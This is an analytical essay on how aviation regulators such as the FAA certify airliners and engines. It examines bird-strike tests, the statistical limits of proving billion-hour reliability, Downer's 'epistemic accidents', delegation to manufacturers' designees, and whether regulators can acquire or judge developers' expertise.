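The new requirement shows that no single speed was the worst for every part of the engine. Somebody had to decide which part to worry about, and engineers had settled on conditions that made the test too easy for the core. The requirement does not show that the pilots were right, because their dispute with the FAA was about the large-bird test.

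This omission was partly foreseeable. In 2000 five commenters asked the FAA to reconsider a European requirement for flocking birds heavier than two and a half pounds, which include geese. The FAA issued its rule without such a requirement and promised to study the question. In 2007 it added a test with large flocking birds, but only for engines bigger than those on Flight 1549.

Some of the judgement was also about money. The FAA wrote in 2000 that no engine of the time could withstand the worst possible combination of birds. Even its modest rule would raise fuel consumption by an estimated 0.2 percent, and the agency weighed that cost against the savings in repairs and lives. Engineers cannot determine how much extra fuel a bird-resistant engine is worth from their familiarity with fan blades.

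### One result, two readings

Engineers may run a test and still disagree about what happened. STS researchers call this interpretive flexibility, meaning that people can read the same result or rule in more than one defensible way.

In its comments on the new core test, General Electric argued that the existing test had already shown the core could withstand a bird, because testers consistently found bird remains on the spinner or at the entrance to the core afterward. The FAA disagreed, citing an expert working group's finding that remains also get into the core when a bird hits the lip of the inlet or the nose of the aircraft. Nobody could measure accurately how much of the bird had entered the core during a certification test. General Electric had an interest in avoiding a new test, but its reading was not absurd, and nobody could tell from the remains alone whether it was right.

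Downer gives a simpler case. An engine that fails after two birds hit the same blade may still pass the test, because the FAA considers such a hit unrepresentative, while an engine that survives may fail the test if the birds missed the right spot.

Rules need interpretation too. Downer quotes the sociologist Brian Wynne, who found in 1988 that experts who seem to be following rules are "needing to make uncertain judgments in less than clearly structured situations". In the proposal for the core test, FAA officials wrote that the existing medium-bird test used a speed of 200 knots. Five companies and trade bodies corrected them. The rule requires the most critical speed in normal flight up to 1,500 feet, so the engineers who apply it have to work out what that speed is.

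In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described a deeper problem, which he called the experimenter's regress. To tell whether a test works, people need to know the correct result, but they need a working test to find that out. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and saw nothing. Either there were no waves of the kind Weber claimed, or the other groups' detectors were no good. To find out whether a detector was good, they needed to know whether it should have detected waves, which was what was in dispute.

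Engine testers are better off than those physicists. They can compare a blade broken on the test stand with blades broken by real birds, and if they have misjudged the test, an accident may eventually expose the mistake, though this may take a very long time for the rarest and worst failures.

### Three billion hours

General Electric asked the FAA to exempt the largest engines from the test for birds entering the core, because industry records showed no power loss from this cause in such engines between 1999 and 2009. The FAA replied that aircraft with these engines had made fewer than two million flights a year, which was too few to prove much.

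Simple mathematics shows how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). To say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, testers need a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through it:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*λ*.

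Fewer than 20 million failure-free flights in ten years could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 7 million flights for General Electric's engines.

The FAA's target for safety-critical systems, an average of over a billion flight-hours between failures, is far more demanding. If the rate is constant, it must be below 1 in a billion per hour. Testers would then need about 3 billion hours without a failure. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one aircraft would have to fly for some 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 342 years, and a single failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. (Downer gives a shorter time, 114,000 years, which is simply a billion hours. A clean run of that length would support the claim with only 63 percent confidence.)

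Two papers from 1993 made the limits of testing well known among software engineers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish that life-critical software was as reliable as it needs to be. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, examined what can be predicted from a record without failures. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees *T* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). When *t* equals *T*, this is one half, so a billion hours without a failure would give only even odds of a billion more.

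Manufacturers try to get round this with redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. By the same logic, two units could meet a target of 1 in a billion per hour if each failed less than once in about 32,000 hours. Showing that a unit is this reliable takes roughly 95,000 hours of testing, which a hundred units could complete in about six weeks.

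But this reasoning holds only if the units fail independently. A flock of birds can enter more than one engine, and a bursting engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. The bird-strike calculation in the FAA's 2000 rule dealt with part of this problem by using the agency's records of how often birds had entered more than one engine on a flight, instead of assuming that such events were independent. It then squared the chance that an engine would lose at least half its power after taking in a bird of a given weight, which assumes that once birds have entered both engines, one engine's loss of power is independent of the other's. To confirm by testing alone that a shared cause disables both units less than once in a billion hours, engineers would again need 3 billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli made this objection to redundant software.

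The calculation assumes that testers know nothing about the system except whether it has failed. Engineers know much more, such as how much load a bolt can bear and how much it will have to bear, so they can trust a bolt after far less testing. This knowledge comes from theories and models, and someone has to judge whether they fit the case. The calculation therefore shows that testing the finished system cannot be the main reason for believing it is this safe, but it does not rule out knowing this by other means.

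### Why airliners are reliable all the same

One objection to this argument is that airliners hardly ever crash. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's observation that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and airliners are far more reliable than most technology. Downer also cites an estimate that a passenger who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. This record suggests that people know how to build safe airliners and that regulators have been approving the right designs.

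Downer accepts this, but credits the service record of earlier, very similar airliners more than the tests. He thinks three practices support one another. Airlines fly the same designs for millions of hours, which reveals rare faults. Manufacturers and investigators study those faults and correct them. Manufacturers otherwise change little from one design to the next, so the lessons still apply.

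Modern airliners have rounded windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1954 after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows. Pressure tests had not revealed this weakness. Downer cites computerised flight controls and composite materials as examples of manufacturers' caution. Both were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

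The FAA's own account of its bird rule supports him. The agency based the rule on records of about 90 million flights. It said it was highly confident in the result for conventional engines, but it agreed in part with commenters who doubted that the rule would work as well for unconventional engines with no history. This account is valuable evidence because the FAA has no sociological theory to defend.

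Other parts of Downer's answer are weaker. Aircraft experts disagree about which changes are small. Downer mentions research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regarded composites as a radical innovation. He replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. He may be right, but if any change that turns out well can count as small in hindsight, no successful airliner could count against his theory.

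Downer's main example of what happens when designers do make a large change is Concorde, which had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. If ordinary airliners are ten times more reliable, as he says, they crash about once in 500,000 flights. At that rate, a fleet making only 50,000 flights would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one crash. Concorde may well have been more dangerous, and Downer notes that it housed its engines in pairs, which regulations forbid in other airliners. But one accident is not enough to measure how much more dangerous it was.

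Service history does not quite confirm the billion-hour target either. Downer reports that the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights during Concorde's years in service. Those flights would have had to average 13 hours each to total 3 billion hours, and the 737 mostly flies short routes. The record shows that the aircraft as a whole is very safe, but regulators who say that each critical system fails less than once in a billion hours are still relying on calculation.

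The record for nuclear reactors is much thinner. About 400 were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, Downer writes, their total operating time would be only a tenth of what regulators would need. Reactors also differ more than airliners do in basic type, generation and adaptation to local conditions such as floods and earthquakes. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that those designs were a poor guide to other plants. Downer points out that, if so, the accident-free years of some plants are equally weak evidence that others are safe.

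Downer concludes that nuclear regulators actually depend on tests and models, while aviation regulators only claim to. This seems right, but an operating record too short to prove regulators right can still show that they were too confident, because refuting an extreme claim of safety takes far less evidence than confirming one. Downer cites estimates of about one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a much higher rate than official assessments had predicted.

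In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems that control nuclear weapons. He again holds that the practices behind aviation's success are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people suppose.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

If tests and models always leave something out, we should expect some accidents even when everyone involved reasons well. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls these epistemic accidents. They happen because engineers had good reasons for a belief that was false.

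His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped in their seats in the open air. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed the aircraft with everyone else alive.

Boeing's designers had expected that the skin might tear and tried to make a tear harmless. They divided the fuselage into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to turn a crack aside. A tear would open a single panel like a flap and let the air out gently. To be safe, they allowed for a crack 40 inches long across two panels. They also expected cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.

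Federal investigators found that flaws in the bonding between layers of aluminium had let salt water in. The water corroded the metal and forced the layers apart, which put more load on the rivets and started fatigue cracks around them. According to Downer, nobody had tested how aluminium would behave with this manufacturing flaw, this arrangement of rivets and this much salt. Boeing's tests for the regulator did not reveal the danger, for the same reason that the designers had missed it.

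Downer contrasts this with what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls a normal accident, in which several ordinary faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. At the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, valves were closed when they should have been open and a tag hid a warning light. Investigators already knew that faults like these occur. An epistemic accident can come from one mistaken belief, and engineers can avoid repeating the mistake once investigators have found it. Downer expects these accidents more often in highly innovative machines, which fits his view that airliners are safe because they change slowly.

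Flight 243 does not fit the idea perfectly. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack. The investigators criticised the airline's maintenance programme, although the airline protested that it had complied with FAA requirements. Better inspections might have saved the aircraft. But nobody seems to have known how suddenly the cracks could overwhelm the straps.

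Fukushima raises a similar difficulty. The plant's sea defences were too low because designers had underestimated how large a tsunami could be, and regulators' models contained the same error. But Downer admits that seismologists arguably knew before the 2011 tsunami that the estimate was too low. Most accidents involve a false belief. Deciding whether people had good grounds for that belief takes judgement, and the people judging already know that the accident happened.

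### Insufficient or useless

Tests can show that an engine is unsafe even if they cannot prove that one is safe, and engines that break on the test stand do not go into passenger service. Downer therefore overstates his case when he writes that the FAA's certification findings "ought to be groundless" because they rest on uncertain tests at every level. The FAA reported in 2000 that several engines designed to its proposed bird-ingestion standards had generally done well in service.

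Downer's account of aviation also depends on tests providing some evidence of safety. Regulators who rely on the record of earlier aircraft must still satisfy themselves that later changes have done no harm, largely by testing and analysing what has changed. Service history reduces how much they need to learn from tests, but they still need the tests.

One of Downer's warnings about misleading tests also shows why tests are useful. In the 1990s a German company altered a soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. Downer says the standard US safety tests used sterile soil and would not have revealed any danger to crops. Researchers in Oregon then tried the bacterium in living soil with wheat growing in it, and the plants died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the company came to releasing the bacterium and how far it would have spread, but the more realistic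 test did reveal a danger. Downer agrees elsewhere that tests bring engineers closer to knowing how a machine will perform, "but not all the way".

That is enough for Premise 1, which requires only that tests leave something for people to judge, whoever those people are. Pilots, European regulators and accident investigators, none of whom built engines, all asked good questions about the FAA's tests in the bird-strike dispute. But when the FAA's working group wanted to know how much of a bird would reach the core at a given speed, engine manufacturers supplied the answers, and at least three of them had already run the simulations.

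## Why developers hold the knowledge, and whether regulators could acquire it

Engine manufacturers could tell the FAA how much of a bird would reach the core because they had needed the answer to design engines. Much of a maker's know-how is likewise a by-product of work that a regulator has no reason to do. Premise 3 is that regulators lack this know-how and cannot get it. To test the claim that they cannot get it, we need to know how makers acquire it and whether regulators could acquire it another way.

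### How know-how builds up inside a manufacturer

Engineers learn a great deal from designs they try and abandon, but a certification file describes the aircraft the manufacturer decided to build and leaves out most of the rejected versions. An engineer who watched an earlier version of a part crack knows which dimension matters and how close the final version comes to cracking too. Manufacturers also learn from aircraft in service. The National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, a chapter of their 1998 report on the FAA, points out that manufacturers collect data from all over the world. They therefore see more of an aircraft's faults than any one airline or national regulator does.

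Engineers, like Collins's physicists, can also change one thing, watch what happens and change another, and they may do this for years before an official sees a test. This advantage can grow. MacKenzie cites the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, who observed that the more people adopt a technology, the more experience they gain with it and the more research they put into it. A manufacturer whose aircraft sell well should therefore increase its lead in knowledge over anyone who only reads about them.

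Manufacturers can also divide the work more finely than regulators can. When the FAA certified the DC-10 in 1971, the aircraft had almost no software. Mead told Congress that the DC-10's successor, the MD-11, used complex software for many critical tasks that a flight engineer had once performed. A manufacturer can hire a team for each new specialty. In 1991, an FAA contractor found that the agency's certification staff needed training in over 100 different areas. A year later, the FAA had 117 engineers and test pilots to certify new airliners, or roughly one for each area.

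Specialisation also limits what the makers know. An expert on brakes relies on a colleague's judgement of the navigation software, and nobody at the company knows the whole aircraft in detail. The managers who decide that an airliner is ready have to combine the opinions of specialists whose work they could not do themselves. A regulator relies on specialists in a similar way, so its position is less unusual than Downer's argument makes it sound.

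Finally, manufacturers encounter new techniques first because they choose which ones to use. By the time a regulator receives an application, the manufacturer may have been working with the new material or computer for years. Project Smart, an internal FAA study in 1987, found that the agency's certification workforce was three to five years behind developments in industry. That is a serious handicap when certifying an aircraft takes about five years, but a lag of limited length suggests that the staff could learn the new techniques, although later than industry did.

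### The certainty trough

People who know a machine well also know what is wrong with it. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance, describes how confidence in a technology varies with distance from it. The people who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy had some doubts, because they knew what had gone into the figures. People who were committed to the missile but only used the figures had the fewest doubts. Outsiders who opposed the missile or favoured a rival weapon had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. He offered it as a rough sketch and did not measure anyone's certainty.

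In aviation, Keith was closer to certification than the head of the FAA was, and more cautious about what it could guarantee. One engineer told Downer that avionics, the aircraft's electronic systems, were probably the least reliable part of a large jet: "They work or don't work given the phase of the moon or something." Certification files are unlikely to include remarks this candid.

A regulator that receives finished reports from designees could easily end up in the "certainty trough", seeing less uncertainty than the engineers do. Its staff have a stake in the certificate but are too far from the work to pick up the doubts that engineers share over lunch. That distance may also keep the regulator from seeing good reasons for confidence.

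Working closely with a technology does not always make people doubt it, though. The weapons designers who trusted their computer programs more once testing stopped were as close to their weapons as anyone. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing, activated in flight. According to Mead, investigators found that nobody had used flight or wind-tunnel tests to check what would happen if a reverser activated at high speed. Engineers learn to doubt what has surprised them, and a maker can be as complacent as an outsider about a failure that neither has seen. An American investigator who assisted the Thai inquiry thought the FAA had added little value in this case, which suggests he thought it could have added more.

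### What the delegation figures show

Downer's evidence that regulators cannot keep up includes several figures on delegation, most from federal audits. The original reports confirm that delegation grew but show that some of the details are wrong.

| Figure | As Downer gives it | In the original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Designees per FAA certification employee | About 3 to 1 in 1980, 11 to 1 in 1992 | 299 designees to 89 staff, then 1,287 to 117, for new airliner designs |
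| Share of work delegated | 90 to 95 percent of all regulatory activities in 1993 | Up to 95 percent of certification activities |
| Engineering designees in 2004 | About 13,400 | 2,725; the larger figure covers individual designees of every kind |
| In-house specialists | 23 needed, 11 posts authorised and 8 filled by 1998 | The same numbers, but in 1993 |

Downer's figure of 13,400 engineering representatives is far too high because it includes every kind of designee. GAO, the federal audit office, counted the designees in *Aviation Safety* (2004), and only about a fifth were the engineers on whom his argument depends. The largest group was 4,945 medical examiners, who certify that pilots are fit to fly and whose examinations Downer himself mentions.

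The 95 percent comes from an internal FAA study of one aircraft, the Boeing 747-400, which the agency certified in 1989. FAA staff estimated that they had delegated 70 to 75 percent in the early 1980s. These are shares of activities, so they do not show how much each activity mattered. Other evidence suggests that important work was also moving to the manufacturers. The audit office's full 1993 report, which Mead presented to Congress, found that FAA staff no longer approved test plans or analyses of hypothetical system failures.

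A shortage of staff would produce figures like these even if nothing kept regulators from acquiring the knowledge. But a rough calculation shows that the growing number of designees per FAA employee explains only part of the change. Between 1980 and 1992, that number rose from 3.4 to 11, a little more than threefold. Over the same period, the ratio of certification work done by designees to work done by FAA staff rose six- to eightfold, from between 2.3 and 3 to 19 (95 percent against 5). Each FAA employee was therefore also doing less of the work relative to each designee.

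Mead reported that the staff had to spend more time monitoring aircraft already in service and writing rules, which the FAA considered more important than certifying new designs. That alone might explain the difference, so the difference does not prove that the staff had met a barrier.

In the certification of the 747-400, Downer reports, the FAA branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated the most, an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. Branches in less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. If the FAA had only been short of people, we would expect it to delegate routine work and keep the novel work for itself, which is what FAA officials told GAO in 2004 that they did. The opposite pattern on the 747-400 is the best evidence in the audits that a lack of understanding was a problem as well as a lack of time.

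Still, the FAA had hardly trained its staff for this work. Of the 12 engineers responsible for approving aircraft software in the Seattle and Los Angeles offices, only one attended a software course between fiscal years 1990 and 1992. The FAA's own study found that, besides the flight management system, its engineers knew little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and had delegated key analyses of them. On earlier aircraft, the FAA had kept those analyses for its own staff. The new brakes may have been harder to understand, but the FAA used to analyse brakes and has probably lost the ability to do so. Downer needs to show that the FAA could not have kept that ability.

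The reasons officials gave for delegating also point mostly to resources. The FAA's *Delegation and Designee Background* records that each time the agency expanded the scheme, it promised faster service and lower costs to government. But it also says that the law was changed in 1950 partly because the agency needed private experts to keep pace with the industry. When GAO asked 62 experts about the strengths of the designee programmes, they ranked additional resources first, quicker approvals second and technical expertise third. They were considering all 18 programmes, however, and the FAA's reliance on 5,000 outside doctors can be explained without supposing that the agency couldn't acquire their knowledge.

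The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) concluded that the extent of FAA oversight depends largely on how much money Congress allocates. It drew on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that an agency may weigh "such practical considerations as staffing and funding" when deciding how closely to supervise a company.

Delegation can also cause the ignorance that seems to justify it. Officials who stop reviewing test plans lose practice at reviewing them, understand the next aircraft less well and have to delegate more. An internal FAA review warned in 1989 that the agency was already delegating as much as it could properly manage, and that delegating more would reduce its ability to understand the designees' work. In the following years, according to Mead, the FAA added an average of 90 designees and three staff a year.

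Managers were still making such choices much later. In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2017), PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, three unions that represented FAA certification staff, objected to a plan to cut the share of certification resources directly involved in the critical stages of approval from about 40 percent to 15. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work. But if managers could choose between 40 percent and 15, the limits of officials' understanding did not dictate how much they delegated.

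### Who else has the knowledge

Downer's first conclusion assumes that few people outside the manufacturer could judge its designs. But the know-how this requires is partly general. People who work with composite materials learn how composites fail, whoever employs them. The rest is specific to the design, such as why the team moved a joint or which test result nobody could explain. A rival's engineer has the general know-how and could learn some of the rest by asking good questions. A former employee may have both, at least until the design changes, though a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from sharing what she knows.

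MacKenzie describes a case in which outsiders found fault with other people's work. In the 1980s, researchers at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory developed a microchip called VIPER, and the press reported that they had mathematically proved its design free of errors. Computer scientists at Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, had the expertise in such proofs to challenge the claim, and they criticised it sharply. VIPER was easier for outsiders to check than an airliner would be, because a proof is meant to be written down for others to check and much of an airliner's design is not.

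Airlines also share a good deal of practical experience. By 1998, more than 100 of them took part to some degree in a British Airways safety information system that combined automated flight data with reports from crews and engineers. Pooling reports from many types of aircraft helped analysts notice rare problems. The National Academies committee nevertheless wanted manufacturers to do the main safety analysis, because it thought they understood their designs in the most detail and would be unlikely to give an outside organisation the proprietary design data needed for the work. The first reason supports Downer, but the second concerns secrecy, which a legislature could overcome by giving a regulator the right to see the data.

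Regulators of large airliners have trouble finding independent experts. In 1993 the United States had only two makers of these aircraft, Boeing and Douglas, so the best-informed people outside either company worked for its main competitor. Boeing took over Douglas's parent company a few years later. Regulators could still turn to Airbus or to European officials, but the FAA had far fewer people to choose from than it would in an industry with dozens of firms. Both the structure of the market and the nature of technical knowledge contribute to its dependence on the developer.

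### Regulators that do the technical work themselves

Some government bodies have acquired what Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call contributory expertise, the ability to do the technical work oneself. Naval Reactors, the US Navy's reactor programme, is probably the clearest example. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, started it in the late 1940s to put nuclear reactors into submarines. The office directs research and design, sets safety standards, approves contractors' work and oversees the reactors until the Navy retires them. Its engineers can challenge a contractor on details because they have taken part in the decisions.

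Several conditions made this possible. The government was the only customer, so the office controlled the money. The office stuck mostly to one basic type of reactor, cooled by pressurised water, so lessons from one ship applied to the next. Its people also stayed, and Rickover himself ran the programme for over thirty years. He was notoriously severe in selecting and training his staff. When he retired in 1982, a presidential order set the director's term at eight years.

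Naval Reactors shows that officials can work closely enough with a complex technology to judge its design. But its officials did so by helping to develop the reactors, and the office is partly under the Navy, which wants to use them. The public would probably not accept the FAA helping Boeing to design an airliner and then certifying it. So the example supports the more careful defence of the strong reading, that officials who get close enough to judge a design give up some of their independence.

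The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, is a better test because it does not develop them. Companies send it data on the individual patients in their trials. FDA statisticians can repeat a company's analysis and run others, for example to see whether the result depends on how the company accounted for patients who dropped out.

The law helps drug regulators learn what developers know. Since 1962, companies have had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug works, and the FDA can refuse approval if they do not. Since 1992, company fees have paid for additional reviewers. The agency also advises companies on the design of important trials before they begin, so its staff can be involved before a company finishes its application.

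FDA reviewers need to know how trials go wrong, not how to invent a drug. They learn this by reviewing trials from many companies, including trials that failed. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, examined FDA records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and found that 23 had never been published. A company sees all its own failures, but FDA reviewers had also seen those of its competitors, so the regulator had some of the advantages that developers usually have.

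This challenges Premise 2, because it suggests that a regulator can sometimes rely on closeness to the tests instead of closeness to the technology. This approach works best when a test directly measures what the regulator wants to know. A trial can show whether patients feel better, even if nobody fully understands why. Trials are much worse at revealing rare harms. By the earlier calculation for flight-hours, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators are concerned with even rarer failures, so they cannot rely on expertise in tests alone.

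The FDA's review of thalidomide also shows that a regulator does not always have to delegate what it cannot yet judge. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that it caused birth defects. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company, until doctors abroad discovered the harm. She had the expertise to recognise a weak case and the authority to wait. But when a drug is good, waiting keeps it from patients who need it, and an aircraft manufacturer whose future depends on a new design will press hard for a decision.

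### Whether hired experts lose their edge

If developers have the know-how, a regulator could hire some of their engineers. The usual objection is that the engineers' judgement would soon be out of date, because they gained it through practice and no longer practise. The weapons designers' experience during the test moratorium supports this, and the problem is worse where the technology changes quickly.

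The FAA had trouble getting technical specialists. In 1979 it set up a programme of in-house specialists in fields such as composite materials and advanced avionics, but by 1993 it lacked 15 of the 23 it said it needed. No posts existed for 12 of those 15. The other three were vacancies in authorised posts, which the agency blamed on an inability to attract qualified experts.

One of the specialists nevertheless showed how useful such a person could be. He learned from someone in the industry that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage skin from growing dangerously large. He told Mead's office that he intervened and that Boeing was reviewing its testing procedures as a result. The FAA engineer in charge had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem. The specialist did not need to know the latest methods of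 aircraft design to see why a missing crack stopper mattered. Some expert knowledge, particularly of past failures, stays useful for a long time. But he learned of the omission through a contact, so he also needed to stay in touch with people still practising.

Regulators could keep skills current by hiring people for limited periods. If engineers come straight from industry, each stays for six years, and the agency replaces them at a steady rate, the average engineer will have been away from industry for three years, which was the lower end of the FAA's lag in 1987. Shorter stays would reduce that average.

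But regulators also need experience of regulating. In 1987, 58 percent of the engineers in the Seattle branch that certified electrical, mechanical and software systems had at least six years of certification experience. By April 1993, only about 17 percent did, and over half of the engineers with primary responsibility for certifying the 777 had never worked on a major certification project. Boeing officials complained that they had to educate a new group of FAA staff each time. The FAA was losing experienced regulators without gaining up-to-date practitioners. It blamed the turnover on the lack of a technical career path, because engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit.

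Frequent rotation therefore suits some posts better than others. A small group of specialists could rotate through the agency while a larger permanent staff learned how certification fails. The permanent staff would keep their skills longer if the agency gave them real technical work. An FDA statistician who re-analyses trials practises the skill her job requires, whereas an FAA engineer who only supervises designees does not.

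### The reading of Premise 3 that survives

The weak reading is defensible, but the strong one, as Downer states it, is not. Regulators can acquire much of the general know-how of a field, and some have learned to do demanding technical work themselves. They are unlikely to know a particular new design as well as the people who built it, at least by the time they have to decide. But this would rule out direct judgement only if judging well required knowing everything the builders know, and the FDA's reviewers and the FAA's specialist on cracks judged well without knowing that much.

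Regulators will find it hardest to judge a design when the field changes quickly, only a few firms work in it, the important failures are too rare to test for, and they are not allowed to delay a decision. Most of these conditions apply to airliners, although their designs change slowly.

The FAA never tried very hard to acquire developers' knowledge, so its record cannot show how difficult that would be, even for airliners. After the 1993 audit, the agency improved its training and told staff when to consult the specialists. It also reassessed how many specialists it needed and decided on 18, but Mead's office noted that it had hired only two more by July 1996.

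## Judging the engineers instead of the machine

A regulator with too few people who understand a new design must rely on outside experts, most of whom work for the manufacturer. Officials then have to decide which of them to believe. Downer thinks they can, and Premise 4 makes the general claim that regulators can judge people where they cannot judge machines. This seems plausible because most of us choose a surgeon without knowing any surgery, though some of us choose bad ones. We therefore need to know what officials can find out about engineers and how reliable that information is.

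### What officials look for in an engineer

According to Downer, the FAA reviews an applicant's qualifications, work experience and job performance before appointing them as a designee. These records show competence better than character. One aviation engineer told Downer that some people understand the technology but "cannot be trusted to do the right thing for the right reason", or put their careers first. The engineer added that colleagues have to respect a designee, because even a brilliant one achieves little if nobody can work with him. The engineer called the decision about where to draw the line a "totally social question".

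Regulators in other industries describe making similar judgments. An official at Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 1996 that one organisation can contain groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others fit for safety-critical work. A regulator in the oil industry described asking contractors not to change key staff without consultation. Both were judging particular teams, which gives a regulator more information than judging a whole company but takes more work.

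Much of this information reaches FAA staff as gossip from the engineers they deal with. Downer expects that if well-placed engineers seriously doubt a design, the FAA will probably notice. This is plausible, but he gives no case in which gossip about an engineer stopped a bad design from flying. In the nearest case, an FAA specialist heard from a contact that Boeing's proposed 777 lacked crack stoppers. That rumour was about a part rather than an engineer, and the specialist had to know about cracks to see why it mattered.

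Downer finds official support in the National Research Council's 1998 report on the FAA. Its committee advised the agency to devote its engineers to improving manufacturers' design teams and processes "rather than trying to identify problems in specific designs". It wanted the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations, including how well they understood the regulations. Downer takes this as recognition that the agency mainly manages people. But the committee was recommending a change, which would have been pointless if FAA engineers had already stopped looking for problems in specific designs. The advice supports the view that regulators *should* judge organisations, but it is weaker evidence that the FAA was quietly doing so.

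Downer also cites a 2004 review in which GAO examined the training records of 90 certification engineers. GAO found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, while many had taken courses in subjects such as leadership and "total quality management". He thinks this reflects the agency's priorities, but a leadership course does not teach engineers to recognise a dishonest colleague, and an agency that simply neglected technical training would have similar records.

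### Gentlemen, assistants and designees

The idea of judging a claim by its witness owes much to the historian Steven Shapin, who studied how people in seventeenth-century England decided which reports of experiments to believe. Few people could watch Robert Boyle's air pump at work, so most had to rely on those who did. Shapin argued that they believed gentlemen, partly because a man with his own income seemed to have little reason to lie. Boyle's paid assistants did much of the work on his apparatus, but people trusted them less because they depended on an employer.

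Designees are in a similar position to those assistants, because the manufacturer pays them. In Downer's account, modern societies trust independent public bodies as they once trusted gentlemen, so people trust the FAA's word more than a designee's. This helps to explain why people accept a certificate, but it does not show that they are right to. Just as a private income did not make someone a good observer of air pumps, independence does not by itself make a regulator a good judge of aircraft.

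The computer scientist John Rushby gave a more practical reason for judging the engineers. In a 1993 report on certifying critical systems, which Downer quotes, he wrote that because engineers cannot measure "how well we've done", they look instead at "how hard we tried". He was writing about systems that must be so reliable that no feasible test could confirm they meet the requirement. An assessor can still check whether a team reviewed its work and followed up the faults it found, and a team that skipped these steps deserves less confidence.

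But careful people can be wrong. An official who judged Boeing's designers by their effort would probably have approved the 737 fuselage that later tore open on Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

### Core sets and people who can talk to them

To judge engineers by reputation, a regulator has to know whose opinion of them counts. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses the term "core set" for the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute. A core set is often small, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen research groups. Downer applies the term to the specialists who design and assess aircraft.

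Someone who deals with a core set may have contributory expertise, which is enough to do the technical work, or only interactional expertise, which is enough to talk competently with those who do it. Collins and Evans based the distinction on their own field, where a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn to discuss physics but rarely contributes to it. Downer thinks FAA staff are in the same position, because they could not design an airliner but can talk with the people who do and learn whom those people respect.

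Collins and Evans use "discrimination" to mean the ability to choose between rival experts. It draws on social knowledge, such as whether someone has relevant experience, has made unreliable claims before, or stands to gain from being believed. For example, in 1996, long after other groups had failed to find the gravitational waves Joseph Weber claimed to have detected, he published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked scientists in the field about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it, as he recounts in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). The others ignored Weber because he had so little credibility left. Yet the paper looked respectable to outsiders, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of a large online physics archive.

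The physicists saved some time. But people who judge by reputation may not notice when someone they have dismissed is right.

Downer's main example is the public dispute over smoking and lung cancer, which he says ended only when courts and policymakers stopped treating scientists funded by the tobacco industry as part of the core set. Outsiders could not have distinguished these scientists' work from that of others, so they judged the scientists by who funded them. If the FAA did the same, it would have to reject nearly all its designees, because the company that wants the certificate pays them.

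### A sociologist among physicists

Collins used himself to test whether someone can understand a field by talking to the people in it. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending the conferences of physicists who study gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He could discuss their work over dinner but could not do a calculation or help build a detector.

One specialist set seven questions, which Collins and a second specialist answered by email. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

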